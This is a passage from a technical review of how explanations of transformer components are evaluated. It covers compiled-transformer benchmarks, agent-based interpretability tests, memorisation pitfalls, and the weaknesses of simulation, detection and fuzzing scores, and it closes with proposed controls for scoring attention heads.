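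These models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have published later scores on FIND. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asking GPT-4o to identify hidden list-processing programs, rules for strings of symbols, and equations. When GPT-4o received only examples, it stopped improving after about ten, while a Bayesian algorithm, which weighs candidate rules by how well they fit the data, kept improving up to 100. Neo and colleagues saw a similar plateau with attention heads.

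GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries. To find out why, Geng and colleagues gave the data from these queries to a fresh copy of GPT-4o as ordinary examples. The second copy did worse, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the first copy testing its own guesses. However, the first copy had also written out its reasoning between queries, so the extra reasoning could also explain the difference.

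Some hidden systems are still difficult for current models. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents experimented on the pins of digital circuits and then had to rebuild the circuits. Claude Opus 5.5 fully succeeded in 21 of 54 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 20.

### A head whose program is known

None of these functions has an attention matrix. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied one by writing a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers. The programs use RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. One example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

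```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line becomes a feed-forward layer that marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second line becomes a head's QK circuit, which makes each token attend to itself and every token before it. The third line becomes that head's OV circuit, which averages the marks over the attended tokens. These are the head's attention weights on the text "x a c x", omitting a start marker that gets almost no attention from these tokens:

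| Attending token | x | a | c | x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| c | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| x | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

The weights are the same for every text of four tokens, because the second line of the program uses only positions. If someone changed "x" to "a" in the first line, the outputs would become 0, ½, ⅓ and ¼, but the attention matrix would not change. An explainer given only attention statistics could correctly report that the head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far, but it could not determine that the head is counting the letter "x".

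Compiled transformers are easier to understand than trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) points out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and that no two features share a direction. In RASP, an attention head also either selects a token or ignores it, with nothing in between. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

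Making the models more realistic can invalidate the known answer. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled number-sorting program into fewer dimensions. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's. It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity instead of in a separate dimension for each position. InterpBench deals with this by training transformers to keep a known circuit while their weights become similar to those of ordinary models.

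*Pando* (2026) instead trains a known decision rule into an ordinary language model. We then know exactly what the model does, but not which heads do it.

### Recovering the roles of components

Some methods recover programs without using a language model's explanations. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network on pairs of programs and their compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of new programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs behaved like the originals. However, the network was trained on Tracr models, whose weights are tidier than those of trained transformers.

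The benchmark from Khan and colleagues is the closest test of what language models can do. It contains 84 small transformers from InterpBench, including one for the "x" program, with 163 components whose roles follow from the source code, 43 of them attention components and 120 feed-forward layers. An agent receives a list of a transformer's components and five examples of its inputs and outputs. For each component, it inspects attention patterns and activations, proposes a role, and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the model. It can try up to three hypotheses.

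At the end, the agent picks one of five labels for each component, describes its role in words, and works out what task the whole transformer performs. In the "x" program, for example, the feed-forward layer is an "indicator" and the head is an "aggregator". Two language models graded the descriptions 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly right) or 1 (right), and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on a trained model.

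| Explainer | Correct labels | Description score | Correct tasks | Correct roles in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

Qwen got 67% of the labels right, which is barely better than the 64% someone could get without running an experiment, by calling every attention component an aggregator and every feed-forward layer a "mapper", the most common label. The 64% figure is correct if every attention component is either an aggregator or a "router". That is probably the case, because the benchmark's 32 aggregators and 11 routers add up to exactly the number of attention components.

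An agent can also work out a transformer's task without understanding its components. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the transformers to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified tasks as well as their own agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four others, it never loaded the model and inferred the task from the examples.

The descriptions are a better measure, and the agents had most of their trouble with them after the first hypothesis. The hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from what they had observed. But GPT-5.4, which designed the soundest tests, wrote code that ran without errors only 52% of the time. Claude's code ran without errors 93% of the time, but its tests were often incomplete.

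Skipping the testing stage lowered the description scores by 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the model. Testing therefore helped, but most of the score came from the initial observations and the models' general knowledge.

### From planted roles to a trained model

Khan and colleagues then applied the same agent to ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier researchers had linked to adding three numbers. They used their own interventions to establish the reference roles, and deliberately included components that look important but have little effect on the answer.

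Gemini had the best description score on the small transformers, but in Llama it got one role right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output resembled the answer. Claude got eight right and two partly right. Ten components are too few to establish which model is better in general, but the results show that a high score on planted roles can be a poor guide to performance on a trained model. The small transformers may contain too few misleading components to lower the score of an explainer that doesn't check whether a component influences the answer.

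A larger test on a trained model found a similar gap. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual task. They gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asked them to find the matching feature among 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B. Experts chose the reference features, so an agent could in principle find a better one.

The ten agents, which included Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, were good at finding features that were active on the right texts. The best scored 93 out of 100 for separating those texts from similar ones, compared with 99 for the experts' features. But when Tan and colleagues added each chosen feature to the model's activations to test whether this moved the output towards the concept, the best agent scored 31 and the experts' features scored 58. The agents often misread their own measurements.

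### When the explainer has read the answer

Well-studied heads seem ideal for testing explainers because they come from trained models and have published explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected six published analyses and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to explain each component. An agent version designed its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. A one-shot version received a fixed set of results, including attention patterns, and answered once. GPT-5 judged which published description each answer matched.

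The two versions did about equally well, and both were competitive with the published work. One possible reason is that Claude had already memorized some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit that GPT-2-small uses for sentences like the one about John and Mary, it recited each head's layer, number and role from memory. The judge also showed signs of having memorized this circuit.

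Claude could recite the published answers, which is easy to overlook because its own answers were imperfect and it never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations also did not use the published terms. One exception was its one-shot answer for L9H9, which described a "name mover" pattern.

To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the experimental results with scrambled ones:

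result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence. If it had ignored the evidence, its accuracy would have stayed the same at every α. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

An explainer may guess the right answer even for a circuit it has not memorised. Without running any experiments, Claude could propose a plausible account of how a model tracks which object is in which box, and that account could be close to the published one. Khan and colleagues reduced the risks of memorisation and guessing by leaving the John-and-Mary circuit out of their benchmark and choosing a Llama circuit published after their explainers' training data ended.

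### When the human answer is incomplete

An explainer can also lose marks for disagreeing with a published answer that is itself doubtful. Researchers had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but Claude's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts from the Pile and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The published label could still be right for the narrow set of sentences it came from. In a study of Llama-7B, they also found that some of the 40 heads labelled as fetching the right object did not clearly behave that way.

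Conversely, an answer can match the published role and still be wrong about the head. In one run, the agent correctly noticed that L9H9 attends to the person who is about to receive something and promotes that person's name. It also concluded that the head specialises in human names. But another of the six published analyses lists the same head among those that help GPT-2-small complete acronyms, where it copies capital letters, such as the "O" of "Officer" after "CE". A judge comparing the agent's answer with the name mover description alone would have no reason to reject the claim that the head specialises in human names.

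Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their parts should barely change the model's predictions. They swap the heads' QK circuits, then separately their OV circuits, and average the two effects:

distance = ½ × (effect of swapping QK + effect of swapping OV)

Each effect is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's predictions before and after the swap. An explainer's groups of similar heads then get a silhouette score from −1 to 1, which is high when heads are close to others in their own group and far from heads in other groups. For the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2-small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups scored −0.28.

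The swap test can show that an explainer has grouped the wrong heads together, but not that a description is right, since an explainer could put two interchangeable heads in one group and misdescribe both.

### A benchmark for attention statistics

There appears to be no benchmark specifically for descriptions of attention statistics. The closest is from Khan and colleagues, but most of its components are feed-forward layers, and its agents can inspect activations and intervene on the model.

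A suitable benchmark could start with compiled or InterpBench-style transformers and give the explainer only attention statistics. It should grade claims about where a head attends, what it writes and whether the output depends on it separately, and give credit for recognising what the statistics cannot show. For the "x" program, the marking scheme might look like this:

| Question | True answer | Best answer from attention statistics alone |
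|---|---|---|
| Where does the head attend? | Evenly to all tokens so far | The same |
| What does it write? | The fraction of them that are "x" | Cannot tell |
| Does the output depend on it? | Yes, entirely | Cannot tell |

The benchmark should include pairs of heads with identical attention but different OV circuits, such as one that counts "x" and one that counts "a". Some heads should have two unrelated behaviours. Others should have a rare exception like the ones in FIND, and explainers should get a separate score for finding it. The benchmark should report explainers' scores beside those of a simple guesser that knows only the type of component.

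The benchmark would also need heads from trained models, because planted roles alone would have made Gemini look like the best explainer. The reference descriptions for those heads should come from work published after the explainer's training data ends, and someone should first check the descriptions on varied text.

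## Can a wrong explanation get a good score?

When the correct explanation isn't known, researchers grade an explanation by how well a scorer can use it to predict what the component does on text. An explanation can pass this test even if it is wrong or leaves out the most important behaviour. Nearly all the evidence comes from neurons and features, because few people have scored explanations of attention heads, but most of the problems also apply to heads.

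### Three ways to score an explanation

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in its 2023 work on neurons. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), OpenAI ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and had GPT-4 explain a neuron from the five excerpts that activated it most. A scorer then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token of ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

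Suppose the explanation is "years" and the text is "She left in 1999". The real activations are 0, 0, 2 and 10, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation is 0.98, and it would be the same if the scorer had predicted 1 instead of 10 for the last token, because correlation ignores scale.

For a head in a causally masked model, the scorer would have to predict 2,080 attention weights for a 64-token excerpt, instead of 64 activations. A few large weights, often those on the first token, would also dominate the correlation.

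Detection takes less compute because the scorer only has to identify which texts activate the component. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that the scorer rates a random active text above a random inactive one. If the scorer gives only yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of its accuracy on active texts and its accuracy on inactive texts. For example, a scorer that correctly classifies 8 of 10 active texts and 7 of 10 inactive ones gets 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

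Unlike a neuron, which can be inactive throughout a text, a head always attends somewhere, so an experimenter would have to define an event to detect, such as a weight above 0.3 on any token except the first. The head explanation score from Neo and colleagues is a kind of detection in which a head counts as active based on its effect on a neuron.

In fuzzing, the scorer receives texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. For the "years" neuron, a correct version marks "1999" and an incorrect one might mark "left". If the scorer accepts all five correct versions but rejects only two of five incorrect ones, the score is the average of 1.0 and 0.4, or 0.70.

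For an attention head, each text would need two marks, one on the attending token and one on the attended token. Only the second mark should move in the incorrect versions. Otherwise the scorer could reject them without any information about where the head attends.

Used this way, none of the three methods tests claims about what a head writes. An explanation of L10H7, the copy suppression head, would score just as well if "suppresses" were changed to "copies".

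### High scores and many errors

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. A score that high means that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700 and tests a random 300 of them.

The researchers looked for two kinds of error. To find cases where an explanation wrongly predicted activity, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, placed each in a sentence and checked whether the neuron fired. To find activity that the explanation missed, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the explanation.

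The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that should have activated them, and the explanations covered only 50% of the phrases that did activate them. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, averaged 0.56. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, said to respond to colours, fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a wrong explanation can get a high simulation score. A neuron fires only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the error will usually show up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%. The explanation would therefore nearly always get a perfect score, even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

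Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. Every explanation in the sample had already scored at least 0.8. The result therefore shows that the original score could not pick out the best of the top explanations, but it gives little evidence about whether that score separates good explanations from poor ones.

The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero. GPT-4 had seen only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, and a neuron may respond to other things when it is weakly active. So the errors show that an explanation can fit a neuron's strongest activations without describing everything the neuron does.

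### Do the explained neurons affect the output?

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the explanations identified neurons that a model uses. Suppose some neurons carry information about years. If an experimenter runs GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" but gives those neurons the values they had for "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001.

They used tasks of this kind on numbers, verb tenses and places. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in a layer by the score of the matching GPT-4 explanation. They then swapped the values of a growing share of these neurons, from the top 1% to the whole layer. For comparison, they also swapped the values of randomly chosen neurons and of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test inputs.

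On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons explained as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer, so the explanations missed neurons that had a large effect.

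OpenAI warned that its explanations cover only how a neuron responds to text and leave out its later effects. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, could help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. But on most of these tasks, someone who used the explanations to choose which neurons to edit would have done no better than picking at random.

### "Attends to the first token"

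The problem with rare cases is at least as serious for attention heads, because many of them put most of their attention on the first token. In an invented example, a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token in 990 of 1,000 rows of its attention matrices. In the other ten rows, a name has just reappeared, and the head puts 85% on the name's earlier occurrence and 10% on the first token.

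The table compares three explanations. For each row, the scorer predicts that all the attention goes to one token. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the measure that Hayes and colleagues used for their programs. The third explanation is false, and the head gives no attention to the verbs it mentions.

| Explanation | IoU, all 1,000 rows | IoU, ten rare rows |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the first token | 0.805 | 0.05 |
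| Attends to the first token, but from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence | 0.817 | 0.74 |
| Attends to the first token, but from a repeated name to the nearest verb | 0.803 | 0.00 |

Across all rows, the true explanation of the rare behaviour scores only 0.014 higher than the false one. A random sample of 20 rows would contain no repeated names 82% of the time, and all three explanations would then get the same score.

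The rare rows could still matter most. If the first token is an attention sink whose vector has length 0.1, and all other vectors have length 1, the contributions add up to 0.19 in an ordinary row and 0.91 in a rare row, nearly five times as much. Weighting the score by contribution would help, but the rare rows make up so little of this sample that scoring them separately would be better.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the same difficulty for features. Its example is a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, so it can't test any explanation of the feature.

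They also object to averages that count every feature equally. Across hundreds of sparse autoencoders, they found that the features contributing most to total activation were systematically less interpretable than the rest. An average over heads could mislead in the same way if it included many sink heads.

### When the scorer doesn't need the explanation

A scorer can also make good predictions from its own knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text classifiers instead of neurons or heads. One classifier sorted short biographies by occupation, and others judged film reviews or labelled emotions. The scorer, a language model, predicted each classifier's answers to new texts.

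The test texts were balanced so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. A scorer that ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would therefore get 0.5. The prompts contained different combinations of explanations and examples of the classifier's answers. In the most important control, the scorer received only the task description and the class names.

With this minimal prompt, scores still exceeded 0.7 on several datasets. A scorer has to match at least 40% of the classifier's *mistakes* to reach 0.7, and here it had no information about how the classifier behaves. The scores were probably this high because the same texts mislead both models. Without this control, readers would probably have attributed a score above 0.7 to the explanation.

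Adding explanations helped only a little with three of the four scorers, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern. The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the score. Two methods both scored 0.712 on average, though they gave very different explanations for biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while the other gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted *against* "dentist".

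Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" is meant to stop the scorer from simply solving the original task, but Poché and colleagues found that it gives higher scores to explanations that reveal the hidden names. They created a useless explanation that states only that Class_1 is, for example, "surgeon", and it scored higher than every real method they tested.

They do not conclude that scorers ignore explanations altogether. The explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The scorers were also small, with no more than 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. A stronger scorer might make better use of an explanation, but it would also know more about the task.

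A scorer can sometimes predict attention without using the explanation. In "The dog chased the ball because it was hungry", the scorer might well choose "dog" when asked where "it" attends. If the head does attend there, even an explanation about punctuation could appear to predict that.

### The same explanation, a different score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores depend on choices that have little to do with the component. They explained and scored roughly 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They then varied one part of the procedure at a time:

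- the collection of texts (the Pile, ordinary web pages, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of example texts, repeated five times
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)
- the design of the sparse autoencoder that produced the features (three designs)

Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoder designs, so the design should affect them more than any other choice. The table shows how much of the variation in scores came from each choice, with Pythia listed first and Apertus second.

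| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 38%, 39% | 60%, 46% | 48%, 29% |
| Draw of examples | 50%, 47% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 8% |
| Explainer | 5%, 5% | 11%, 9% | 11%, 6% |
| Wording | 4%, 5% | 8%, 13% | 29%, 57% |
| Autoencoder design | 2%, 3% | 1%, 15% | 0%, 0% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from those in the main text. Each column adds up to about 100%, so the percentages leave out differences between features. They show that the design mattered less than the rest of the procedure, but they don't show how much of a feature's score is noise.

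A separate measure gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, so 1 would mean that every feature keeps its score. For simulation on Pythia, it was 0.86 when only the wording changed, 0.57 when the explainer changed and about zero when new examples were drawn. For detection, the values were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.18, in the same order. Fuzzing is supposed to test meaning, so its value of only 0.24 when the wording changed is a bad sign.

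For one feature, five draws of examples led to five almost identical explanations, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. We therefore can't tell whether scores are reliable by checking whether the explanations agree.

The effect of the draw on simulation is probably exaggerated. The *average* simulation score over about 240 Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws. Luck with individual features should mostly cancel out, so something that affected all the features, such as a shared set of comparison texts, probably changed too. Although van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a prediction for each token, they ask for one number per text in the prompt they print, and a correlation over a few texts is noisier than one over hundreds of tokens.

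The effect of the text collection is harder to interpret. A feature may behave differently on computer code than on Wikipedia, and its score should then differ too. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and the ordinary web pages. For simulation, the ten highest-scoring features on the Pile overlapped less with the ten highest-scoring on the web pages than expected by chance.

### Good scores in untrained models

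A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a test for learned concepts should give it low scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

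Fuzzing and detection scores were often similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. In a further control, a trained model received random noise in place of each token's starting vector, with new noise every time the token appeared. Scores for the features from this control were close to chance. The tests could therefore be used to identify activity with no consistent connection to the text, but not to reliably tell a trained model from an untrained one.

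This happens because even a random transformer processes a word in much the same way each time it appears. Many of its features fire on a single word, such as "papers" or "small", which makes them easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens on which each feature fired. Features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens in the trained models but not in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

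A high score means that a feature's activity can be predicted from its explanation, not that the model learned the feature or uses it.

The explainer also gave meanings to features that had none. One feature in a random model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama's explanation was that it responded to nouns for people or entities that have authority over something.

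*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test that used trained language models and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the features' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their explanations, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test that edited the model's activations, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

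The version with movable directions is only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it could gain a learned component up to three-quarters as long as the random one. Still, the small gap shows that a good explanation score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

Neither study tested attention heads, but the same thing could happen with them. Before training, a transformer's weights are usually small, so each head's attention scores are close to zero and the softmax spreads attention almost evenly. The explanation "attends equally to all tokens so far" would then be accurate and get a nearly perfect score, even though the head has learned nothing.

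### Controls for scoring attention heads

Scores still contain useful information. The explanations that Huang and colleagues tested had an average F1 of 0.56, compared with zero when they paired explanations with random neurons. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, detection scores stayed fairly stable when the explainer or the wording changed, provided the test texts stayed the same. Scoring is also much easier to apply to millions of components than interventions. Experimenters can reasonably use scores to rank explanations if they use the same texts and scorer for all of them and compare each score with suitable controls.

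| Control | How to apply it to a head | The problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled statistics | Shuffle the attended tokens in the explainer's prompt, then score the new explanation on the real head | The explainer wrote something plausible without using the data |
| Another head's explanation | Give the scorer an explanation of a different head in the same layer | The explanation is too general to describe this head |
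| No explanation | Ask the scorer to predict attention from the text alone | The scorer is relying on its own knowledge |
| Random model | Repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights | The pattern doesn't depend on training |
| Counterexamples near the boundary | Test texts that almost fit the explanation, and texts that only just fit | The explanation is too broad or too narrow |
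| Intervention | Change the head's attention or output and measure the effect on the model | The head doesn't affect the output as claimed |

The first three controls use the same test texts as the real explanation, so their scores are directly comparable. Here are invented detection scores for two heads:

| What the scorer received | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| The head's own explanation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
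| An explanation from shuffled statistics | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Another head's explanation | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| No explanation | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Head A has the higher score, but its explanation raises the score only 0.04 above what the scorer gets with an explanation of the wrong head. Head B's explanation raises it by 0.17, so Head B's explanation is more informative. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases that a classifier gets wrong. For heads, an experimenter could similarly include more texts on which the scorer fails without an explanation.

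The random model needs a different comparison because its heads have their own explanations. If those explanations score as well as the ones for the trained heads, the experimenter needs other evidence that training produced the behaviour, such as a pattern that appears only in the trained model.

Good counterexamples differ from a typical case in just one way. For the invented head that attends from repeated names, they could include a repeated noun that is not a name, a new name that resembles an earlier one, and a name that appears for the third time. Each type should make up a fixed share of the test, however rare it is in ordinary text. Huang and colleagues did something similar for neurons by generating phrases directly from each explanation.

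The experimenter should also repeat the scoring with several random draws of texts. Van der Ben and colleagues advise caution if stable differences account for less than half of the variation in scores, or if the top-scoring sets overlap by less than twice the amount expected by chance.

Interventions need controls too. Replacing a head's attention with the pattern its explanation predicts should do less damage than using a pattern predicted by another head's explanation, but the wrong-category programs from Hayes and colleagues show that this test can be easy to pass. To test a claim about what the head writes, the experimenter has to measure the output. For example, GPT-2-small repeated "love" after L10H7 was removed, which contradicts any claim that the head copies.
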